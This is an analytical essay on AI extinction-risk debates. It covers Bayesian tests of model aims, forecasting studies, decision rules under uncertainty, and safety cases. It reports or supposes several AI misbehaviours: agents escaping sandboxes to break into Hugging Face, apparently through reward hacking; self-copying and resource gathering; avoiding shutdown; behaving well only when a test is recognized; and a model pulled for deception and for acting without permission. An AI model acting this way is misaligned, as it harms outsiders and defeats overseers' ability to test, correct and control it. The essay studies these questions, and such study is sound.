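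Researchers could test both comparisons. Before training a model, they could use only the training data and the rewards to predict how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, and write those predictions down. If the predictions kept coming true as the situations became stranger, that would favor Barnett and colleagues' view.

### What friendly behavior shows

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is that most AI use is ordinary. Every day, millions of people use AI systems in situations that never appeared in the training data, often after developers have given the systems new tools. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would most naturally predict that these systems would plot to kill everyone, but people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

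Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly answer is poor evidence about a model's aims, because developers trained the model repeatedly until it gave friendly answers. A likelihood ratio shows how poor. Suppose a chatbot either has aims compatible with people's or has aims that would lead it to harm people if it ever became powerful. Its training has worked so well that it would be friendly in 99.9% of ordinary conversations if its aims were good, and in 99.8% if they were bad:

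99.9% ÷ 99.8% ≈ 1.001

One friendly conversation is therefore almost no evidence. Ten thousand would be strong evidence only if each were an independent test, in which case we could multiply 1.001 by itself ten thousand times and get about 22,000. But if training taught a badly aimed model to be friendly in one ordinary conversation, it probably taught it to be friendly in the others too.

Good behavior is better evidence in a situation where training didn't reward it and where a badly aimed system would have something to gain by misbehaving. Suppose an agent comes across a way to copy itself to another computer, which it doesn't need for its task. With invented numbers, and starting from a 50% chance that its aims are bad:

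| What the agent does | Chance if its aims are good | Chance if its aims are bad | New chance that its aims are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the opportunity alone | 95% | 50% | 34% |
| Copies itself | 5% | 50% | 91% |

Here self-copying is stronger evidence of bad aims (a likelihood ratio of 10) than good behavior is of good aims (a ratio of 1.9).

The test loses most of its value if the agent can tell it is a test. If a badly aimed agent recognized the test and left the opportunity alone 94% of the time, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.01. S.K. thinks leading AI systems probably can tell when people are testing them. S.K. also points out that no known model could survive without people or take over the world. A system that understood its situation would therefore have no reason to attempt a takeover yet, whatever it wanted.

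So the lack of plots is weak evidence against a patient, calculating AI, but stronger evidence against theories in which an AI with bad aims would act on them early and clumsily. It should also worry anyone who treats misbehavior as strong support for the book. In the example, copying raises the chance of bad aims from 50% to 91%, so passing up the opportunity must lower it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count blackmail in a test as evidence for their theory and treat good behavior in the same test as no evidence.

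Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make models as capable as today's behave in a friendly way, yet have always found new evidence compatible with their theory. If a theory fits friendly and unfriendly behavior equally well, neither should make anyone more confident in it.

Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They are right that a mere possibility proves nothing. But people dismiss this one mainly because they know from long experience that poisoners are rare. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner. If every poisoner brings cookies, and so does one in ten of the others, then the chance that a coworker who brings cookies is a poisoner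 is still only about one in 100,000.

Nobody has comparable experience of minds that developers trained to be friendly. One person might think a third of such systems would have dangerous aims, while another thinks one in a million would. They can both watch the same friendly chatbot for a year and hardly come any closer to agreeing.

### Before and after

Even a very good test of a weak system may provide little evidence about a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap between "before", when the AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it can do both. Safety methods that engineers could test only before the gap therefore have to work on the first try after it.

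Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will also pass through stages where they can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and that developers can correct problems as they appear. They make the same point about genetically engineering people to be smarter. After many generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but there would be plenty of time to notice trouble before then.

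They also think the record so far supports them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, models became much better at following instructions. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in later versions, rather than by solving alignment in theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of people trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. Whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly wouldn't matter much, because once mature they would turn on their captors together. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But the example does show that the disagreement is about warning signs. The dragons are dangerous because they give no sign of what they will do until they are strong enough to do it.

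To see how much this matters, suppose AI has to become a thousand times more capable before it can kill everyone, and developers can get there in one leap or in ten steps. Each step's worth of progress has a 5% chance of introducing a fatal fault.

| How AI advances | Share of faults that developers catch in time | Chance that a fatal fault survives |
|---|---|---|
| One leap | None | 40% |
| Ten steps, visible faults | 90% | 5% |
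| Ten steps, hidden faults | 10% | 37% |

Advancing in steps cuts the risk by a factor of eight if developers can see the faults, but hardly helps if the faults stay hidden. Barnett and colleagues' argument therefore depends both on AI advancing gradually and on developers continuing to catch the faults that matter.

The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence about faults that users could see, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which they noticed and complained about. It is weaker evidence about faults that a model has some reason to hide, because users can't complain about what they don't notice. The comparison with genetic engineering is also too reassuring about time, because a new generation of people takes decades to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months.

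Developers can still learn something about the gap from the models they have. Each time a company trains a stronger model, it can check whether the methods that worked on the last one still work. A method that held up through six generations deserves more trust than one that needed repairs each time. But the seventh generation might be the first that could win a fight with humanity, and in that case the earlier successes would be helpful but not conclusive evidence.

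Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar comparison between what AI can do and how well people can control it. They write this as

gap = AI's capabilities − capacity for control

If AI capabilities grow faster than control, the gap between them widens. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can calculate the gap yet. A widening gap also wouldn't prove that control had become inadequate, since there may have been much more control than needed at the start.

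### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which gave both sides something new to explain. LeCun said that the sandboxes leaked. That explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to.

Yudkowsky and Soares could say that they expected something like this, because on their theory, training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to get past obstacles, including a sandbox. Barnett and colleagues also had some claim to have expected it. In November 2025, they wrote that the most plausible future risks from AI are those with direct precedents, and they gave reward hacking as an example. A system hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what its developers wanted. An agent that broke into a company to do better on a task would be an alarming case of reward hacking.

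If such a break-in was about equally likely under both theories, it shouldn't change anyone's mind about which is right. It should still lower people's confidence in the developers, because it showed that a leading company can let its agents attack another firm by accident, which someone could have denied before July.

The agents' motive would be more informative than the break-in. If they wanted only a better score, they were pursuing something close to what training had rewarded, and Barnett and colleagues could treat this as one more fault to fix. If they had also tried to keep computing power or copies of themselves for use after the task, that would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. The case for correcting problems step by step will gain support if OpenAI fixes the cause and later, stronger agents stop attacking outsiders, and lose support if similar break-ins continue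 in new forms after each fix.

For a damaging break-in to lead to extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki write, the harm would have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop it, it would have to become a catastrophe for civilization, and the survivors would have to fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. A break-in shows that an AI can get out of a sandbox and affect the outside world, but it provides very little evidence about whether scattered groups of people could survive what a superintelligence might do.

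### Skeptics and worriers look for a test

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tried to find out which observations would change people's minds. In April and May 2023 it held an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and they published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

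Eleven participants were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts who were worried about it. The organizers found these experts through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, including in video calls between one skeptic and one worried expert. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried expert.

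The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the human population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. The definition didn't include humans losing control to AI but still living comfortably.

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%, but often not because of the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

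Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median worrier gave 88%. But the worriers expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the probability of some very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worriers at 40%, much closer than their estimates for this century.

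### The questions that moved people

The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues used these to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two estimates of catastrophe, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the participant's current estimate.

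These are the median answers to some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Worriers: chance of event | Worriers: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second worse than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
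| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.21% |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Solving alignment would remove nearly all of the worriers' fear but wouldn't affect the median skeptic. The skeptics would respond more to deaths or demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the worriers and superforecasters for the skeptics.

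The question about copying, resources and shutdown did most to bring the groups together. It asks whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all three outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants who were typical of how far it would narrow the disagreement, a skeptic they call Blake and a worrier they call Yael:

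| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more. They will agree more only if evaluators don't find them and Yael becomes less worried. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap should shrink by about 5% on average, to 21.48 points. (The rounded figures above give about 4.5%.) So the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95% of a typical disagreement in place.

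Part of the reason is that someone who now gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't expect to change her mind much. If she thought there was a 20% chance that new evidence would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.2%. Likewise, if both sides of a large disagreement expected some observation to bring them together, they would already be closer.

Surprisingly, the prospect of laboratory demonstrations did not change the median estimate in either group. Participants considered whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems in different fields pursuing the instrumental goals that the theory predicts, such as gaining resources. One worrier thought such behavior was easy to demonstrate, and one skeptic expected it only to make people trust AI less with independent tasks. This gives little hope that more experiments of this type would settle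 the dispute, although Barnett and colleagues complain that there are too few.

The answers also changed with how long people thought. When the worriers spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median estimate of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. One worrier said 90% and another said 6%, perhaps because they disagreed about whether the disasters would frighten governments into acting or show that nobody could control AI.

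Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* discussed what the deadlock shows. One suggested that worriers have to rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while skeptics can just say nothing like it has ever happened. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that if an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should trust it less. Both seem right. The worriers' prediction requires a long argument, but that doesn't make the argument more reliable.

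### Better questions from interviews

The institute also tried another way to find informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters. They asked each person to name events that would greatly change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which they gave to eight superforecasters.

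To compare questions, they measured how much of a forecaster's uncertainty each answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

−*p* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest at 50%. An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how the measure works. Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, so her uncertainty is 0.500. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her average uncertainty afterwards will be

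0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 ≈ 0.490

The answer removes 0.010 of her 0.500, or about 2%. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove 100%.

The best question McCaslin and colleagues found, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would take away important freedoms from part of a country's population, for example by freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting. A question about AI developers having to disable a power-seeking system scored 1.6%.

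These scores are low, but popular questions scored even lower. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. With only eight forecasters, the exact ratio is unreliable, but the result suggests that many people are forecasting events from which they would learn little about extinction. The scores measure how much one forecaster would learn, so they don't show whether a question would reduce disagreement between skeptics and people who are worried about extinction.

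### Predictions made in advance

The best tests of the two theories would be observations that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and Barnett and colleagues don't, or the reverse. Three seem promising:

- **Resources that a task doesn't need.** If capable agents increasingly gather money, computing power or copies of themselves that their tasks don't require, even though training never rewarded it, that would favor Yudkowsky and Soares. If they gather only what training has rewarded them for gathering, that would favor Barnett and colleagues.
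- **Hidden faults.** One team could deliberately train a model to have a secret aim, and another could try to find it without knowing what it was. If the searchers kept succeeding as models grew stronger, developers would have a reason to think they could catch faults in time. If they succeeded with weak models and failed with strong ones, gradual progress would offer much less protection.
- **Behavior in strange situations.** If researchers could predict from the training alone what a model would do in situations very unlike its training, that would be evidence that developers get what they train for.

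None of these would show what a superintelligence will do, but each would test a premise that the two sides dispute.

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for never making clear predictions, but their own essay doesn't name an observation that would change their minds either. One commenter on the essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon. Such a bet would test how fast AI is improving, but people who agree about that can still disagree completely about whether AI is dangerous.

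In 2023, participants in the adversarial collaboration recorded how likely they thought each event was and how it would change their extinction estimates. Most of the outcomes will be known in 2030. But the participants may not change their estimates as they predicted. Worriers often expected particular AI policies to make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

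People may also disagree about whether an event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues' question about power-seeking is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it shows behavior such as hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face was certainly hacking, but it could settle the question only if stopping some agents counts as disabling the system they run on.

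The question that best united Blake and Yael is whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It has a different limitation, which is that Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute whether AI would want to do these things. One skeptic in the collaboration said that a "yes" wouldn't necessarily alarm him, because models might barely have these abilities, might never use them to harm anyone, and would probably frighten people into building better safeguards.

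## How to act without a trusted number

Most of these tests won't have results for years, and governments and companies have to decide what to do about superintelligence in the meantime. Doing nothing is also a decision, and it could be the wrong one.

### Who has to give reasons

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who predicts a horse race doesn't have to explain the prediction, but a government that restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, has to justify the restriction to the people and companies who would benefit from those models. They needn't accept a forecaster's 10% estimate as a reason.

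Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same burden of proof to evidence. They look for reasons extinction estimates might be too high and set aside reasons they might be too low, because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. This is consistent as a rule about who must justify a law, but it is a poor way to find out how large the risk is, because someone who looks for errors in one direction will mostly find errors in that direction.

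A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone else to the risk, most of whom never agreed to it. A reasonable person could reject that too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they say precaution needs a stronger justification if a milder measure would work, if the burden falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses its normal procedures. They mostly discuss people who misuse AI, but if a superintelligence escaped control, its developer would share responsibility for the harm, so a restriction on developers would be easier to justify.

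The public may accept more restriction than this argument suggests. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people with reasonable objections even when they are outnumbered, and someone can support safety rules without supporting a ban.

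### What policymakers could use forecasts for

Molly Hickman, the Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks policymakers need forecasts even of events without clear precedents. Governments have to divide their attention among asteroids, climate change and AI. She argues that a speculative case about a large risk can matter more to that decision than a rigorous case about a tiny one.

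She also values forecasts for how they change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February. Those forecasters had a steady supply of relevant news and a deadline about a year away, which forecasters of extinction don't have.

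One of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows that numbers can reveal a mistake nobody could catch in a phrase like "very unlikely". She imagines someone who gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the person's estimate of extinction should already be at least ten times higher.

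Hickman's most useful suggestion is that policymakers should worry less about the exact probability of extinction and more about which events would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. But they object to governments relying on a probability of extinction.

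### Whether restrictions would backfire

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the argument against restrictions that they had postponed. They argue that many organizations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls to limit powerful AI to a few developers. If the controls worked, many products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. If someone then leaked a model, people who had relied on the restrictions would have few other defences.

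Their later essay compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although building one requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would last. The argument that it would make things worse is weaker, because it mostly concerns misuse. If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, having fewer developers leaves fewer opportunities for somebody to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access might be necessary in that case, and that open models could help to unleash such a system, but they worry more about what people will do with AI. Their confidence that restrictions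 would backfire depends on that worry, and people who are more worried about losing control of AI have no reason to share it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their examples include research on AI risks, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and a duty to report AI failures. A commenter on their 2024 essay added that governments should also check that their policies help if the risk is high. Most of these examples pass that test. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and open models, which isn't robust by their own definition because they say it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

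### Choosing under deep uncertainty

People face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on how something works, what might happen or how likely each outcome is. A planner then can't just choose the option with the best average result, because people don't agree on how to calculate the average. She can list several possible futures, work out how each option would do in each one, and look for an option that does tolerably well in all of them. She also has a reason to prefer options she can reverse if she learns more.

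Suppose a government can let AI development proceed or restrict it. These invented losses combine everything people care about, and 100 is the average harm if AI is dangerous and nobody restricts it:

| | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Restrict | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the smallest loss available in the same future. If AI is dangerous, the loss is 100 from proceeding and 20 from restricting, so the regret from proceeding is 80. If AI is safe, the loss is 10 from restricting and zero from proceeding, so the regret from restricting is 10. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is restriction. The government doesn't need a probability to apply this rule.

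If the government does have a probability *p* that AI is dangerous, it can compare expected losses:

proceed: 100*p*

restrict: 10 × (1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 10 + 10*p*

Restriction is better when *p* is above 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 12% or more. So with these losses, whether restriction is better depends on which expert's estimate is used.

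The threshold depends on the losses as well:

threshold = cost of restricting if AI is safe ÷ (that cost + harm that restricting prevents if AI is dangerous)

Doubling the harm of restricting safe AI from 10 to 20 raises the threshold to 20%, and cutting it to 1 lowers the threshold to about 1.2%. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right that a modest slowdown would do little harm, even fairly low estimates of the danger could justify one.

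Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make dangerous AI worse, so the 20 in the table becomes 110. Proceeding is then better whether AI is safe (0 against 10) or dangerous (100 against 110), and no estimate of the risk could justify restriction.

But the government may not know whether restriction would help or backfire. If it gives each outcome a 50% chance, the average loss from restricting dangerous AI is 65, and restriction is worthwhile only when *p* is above 22%. Minimax regret still favours restriction, because its largest regret is 10, while proceeding has a regret of 80 if restriction would have helped. So the possibility of backfiring isn't enough to rule out restriction. Opponents of restriction need evidence that it would probably backfire, or that it would do much more damage than in this example.

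Minimax regret gives the same answer whether a danger has a 50% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance, so anyone can change the answer by adding a far-fetched disaster to the list of futures. To exclude such disasters, the government has to judge them too unlikely to matter, which is itself a judgment about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about expected losses. They compare reasoning from a tiny chance of an enormous loss to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternity in hell outweighs whatever they give up by believing.

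Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change which option the rule recommends. Suppose the government could race ahead without safety tests, gaining 75 if AI is safe and losing 120 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets are now 80 for proceeding, 85 for restricting and 100 for racing. The rule now recommends proceeding instead of restricting, even though the payoffs for both are unchanged.

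Robust policies depend less on a trusted probability. Suppose that better research and early warning bring a gain of 1 if AI is safe and reduce the loss to 70 if it is dangerous. They are better than doing nothing in both cases, so a government should adopt them whatever it thinks of the risk. But restriction would be better still if *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, were above 18%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments can start with measures that almost everyone could accept, but this doesn't settle whether they should go further.

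### How much risk growth is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who can reject AI that takes over the economy, leaving consumption to grow by 1.75% a year, or accept it and hope for much faster growth. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once. The planner should accept AI only if the risk is below

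1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI that goes well)

With 30% growth under AI, and future welfare discounted by 3% a year, the result depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's discussion gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table of results has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.)

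At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so there is always more to gain. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already near it have little reason to risk their lives for more. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, and most of the studies they draw on support this choice.

The 0.28% also depends on how close to the ceiling people are now. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the welfare of someone who consumes *C* times the minimum needed to survive is

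2 − 2 ÷ √*C*

which can never reach 2. The paper's results imply that *C* is about 47,000 today, so people already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare. If *C* were 50, they would have 86% of it, and repeating the calculation gives a highest acceptable risk of about 9%.

A planner whose threshold for acceptable extinction risk was 0.28% should reject AI even on the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%. One whose threshold was 9% should accept it on the AI experts' median of 3%, unless the risk is much higher once somebody builds superintelligence. Either planner could decide without a precise estimate if she was confident that the risk was above or below her threshold. But people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about the threshold.

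The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which many people who want a slowdown are asking for. And real decisions may not be up to a benevolent planner. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide, and suspect those people are unusually willing to risk extinction.

### Proof instead of prediction

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a dilemma for policymakers. Rules written before anyone understands the risks may be badly designed, but research could take decades to mature, and waiting that long could mean tolerating a lot of risk. Karnofsky suggests that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by adopting rough versions early and improving them as problems appear, though this approach works only for mistakes that people survive.

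A stricter approach is to make developers show that a system is safe before they go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behavior at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

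*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI's safety review of training runs is meant to work. The training team explains how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave. Someone outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all the affected training immediately.

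Safety cases answer much of the original objection. LeCun says that nobody can discuss how to make a machine safe before it has a design, and developers can write a safety case once the design exists. Andreessen asks for testable claims, and a safety case can contain many, such as the claim that an agent can't reach the internet from its sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to do this. If one succeeds, the claim is false, so people can test it without waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct.

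A safety case also reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof, since the developer has to justify going ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor have no obvious reason to object if a company adopts safety cases voluntarily, but a government that made them compulsory would still have to justify that to the public. And someone would have to decide what counts as "acceptably safe", which brings back the disagreement about acceptable risk.

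OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes hold back a model. It scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the decision. The blogger didn't know whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

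OpenAI found those faults in a model it had already trained. Finding them after training might be too late with a superintelligence, because the system could become dangerous during training. In that case, developers would have to write the safety case before the system existed, using evidence from weaker models. They would know its planned architecture and training method but not what it would learn, so the safety case would be partly a prediction. It would also face the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe between "before" and "after".

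Developers also have to know when to stop and make their case. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only by proving their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it also says the standards must accommodate different technical approaches. Perplexity suits language models, but it would be hard to apply to some routes to superintelligence. LeCun's world models don't predict text, and a large group of agents might be far more capable than the perplexity of any one of them suggests.

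AI that designs its own successors would make the timing worse. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes the concern that researchers will have less time to evaluate each new model as AI takes over more of its development. Suppose a new model takes six months to build and two months to examine, so the examination makes each generation take a third longer. If AI cuts the building time to two weeks and the examination still takes two months, a developer that examines every model will take about five times as long per generation as a rival that skips the examination. AI could speed up the examination too, but then people would have to trust the AI that did it.
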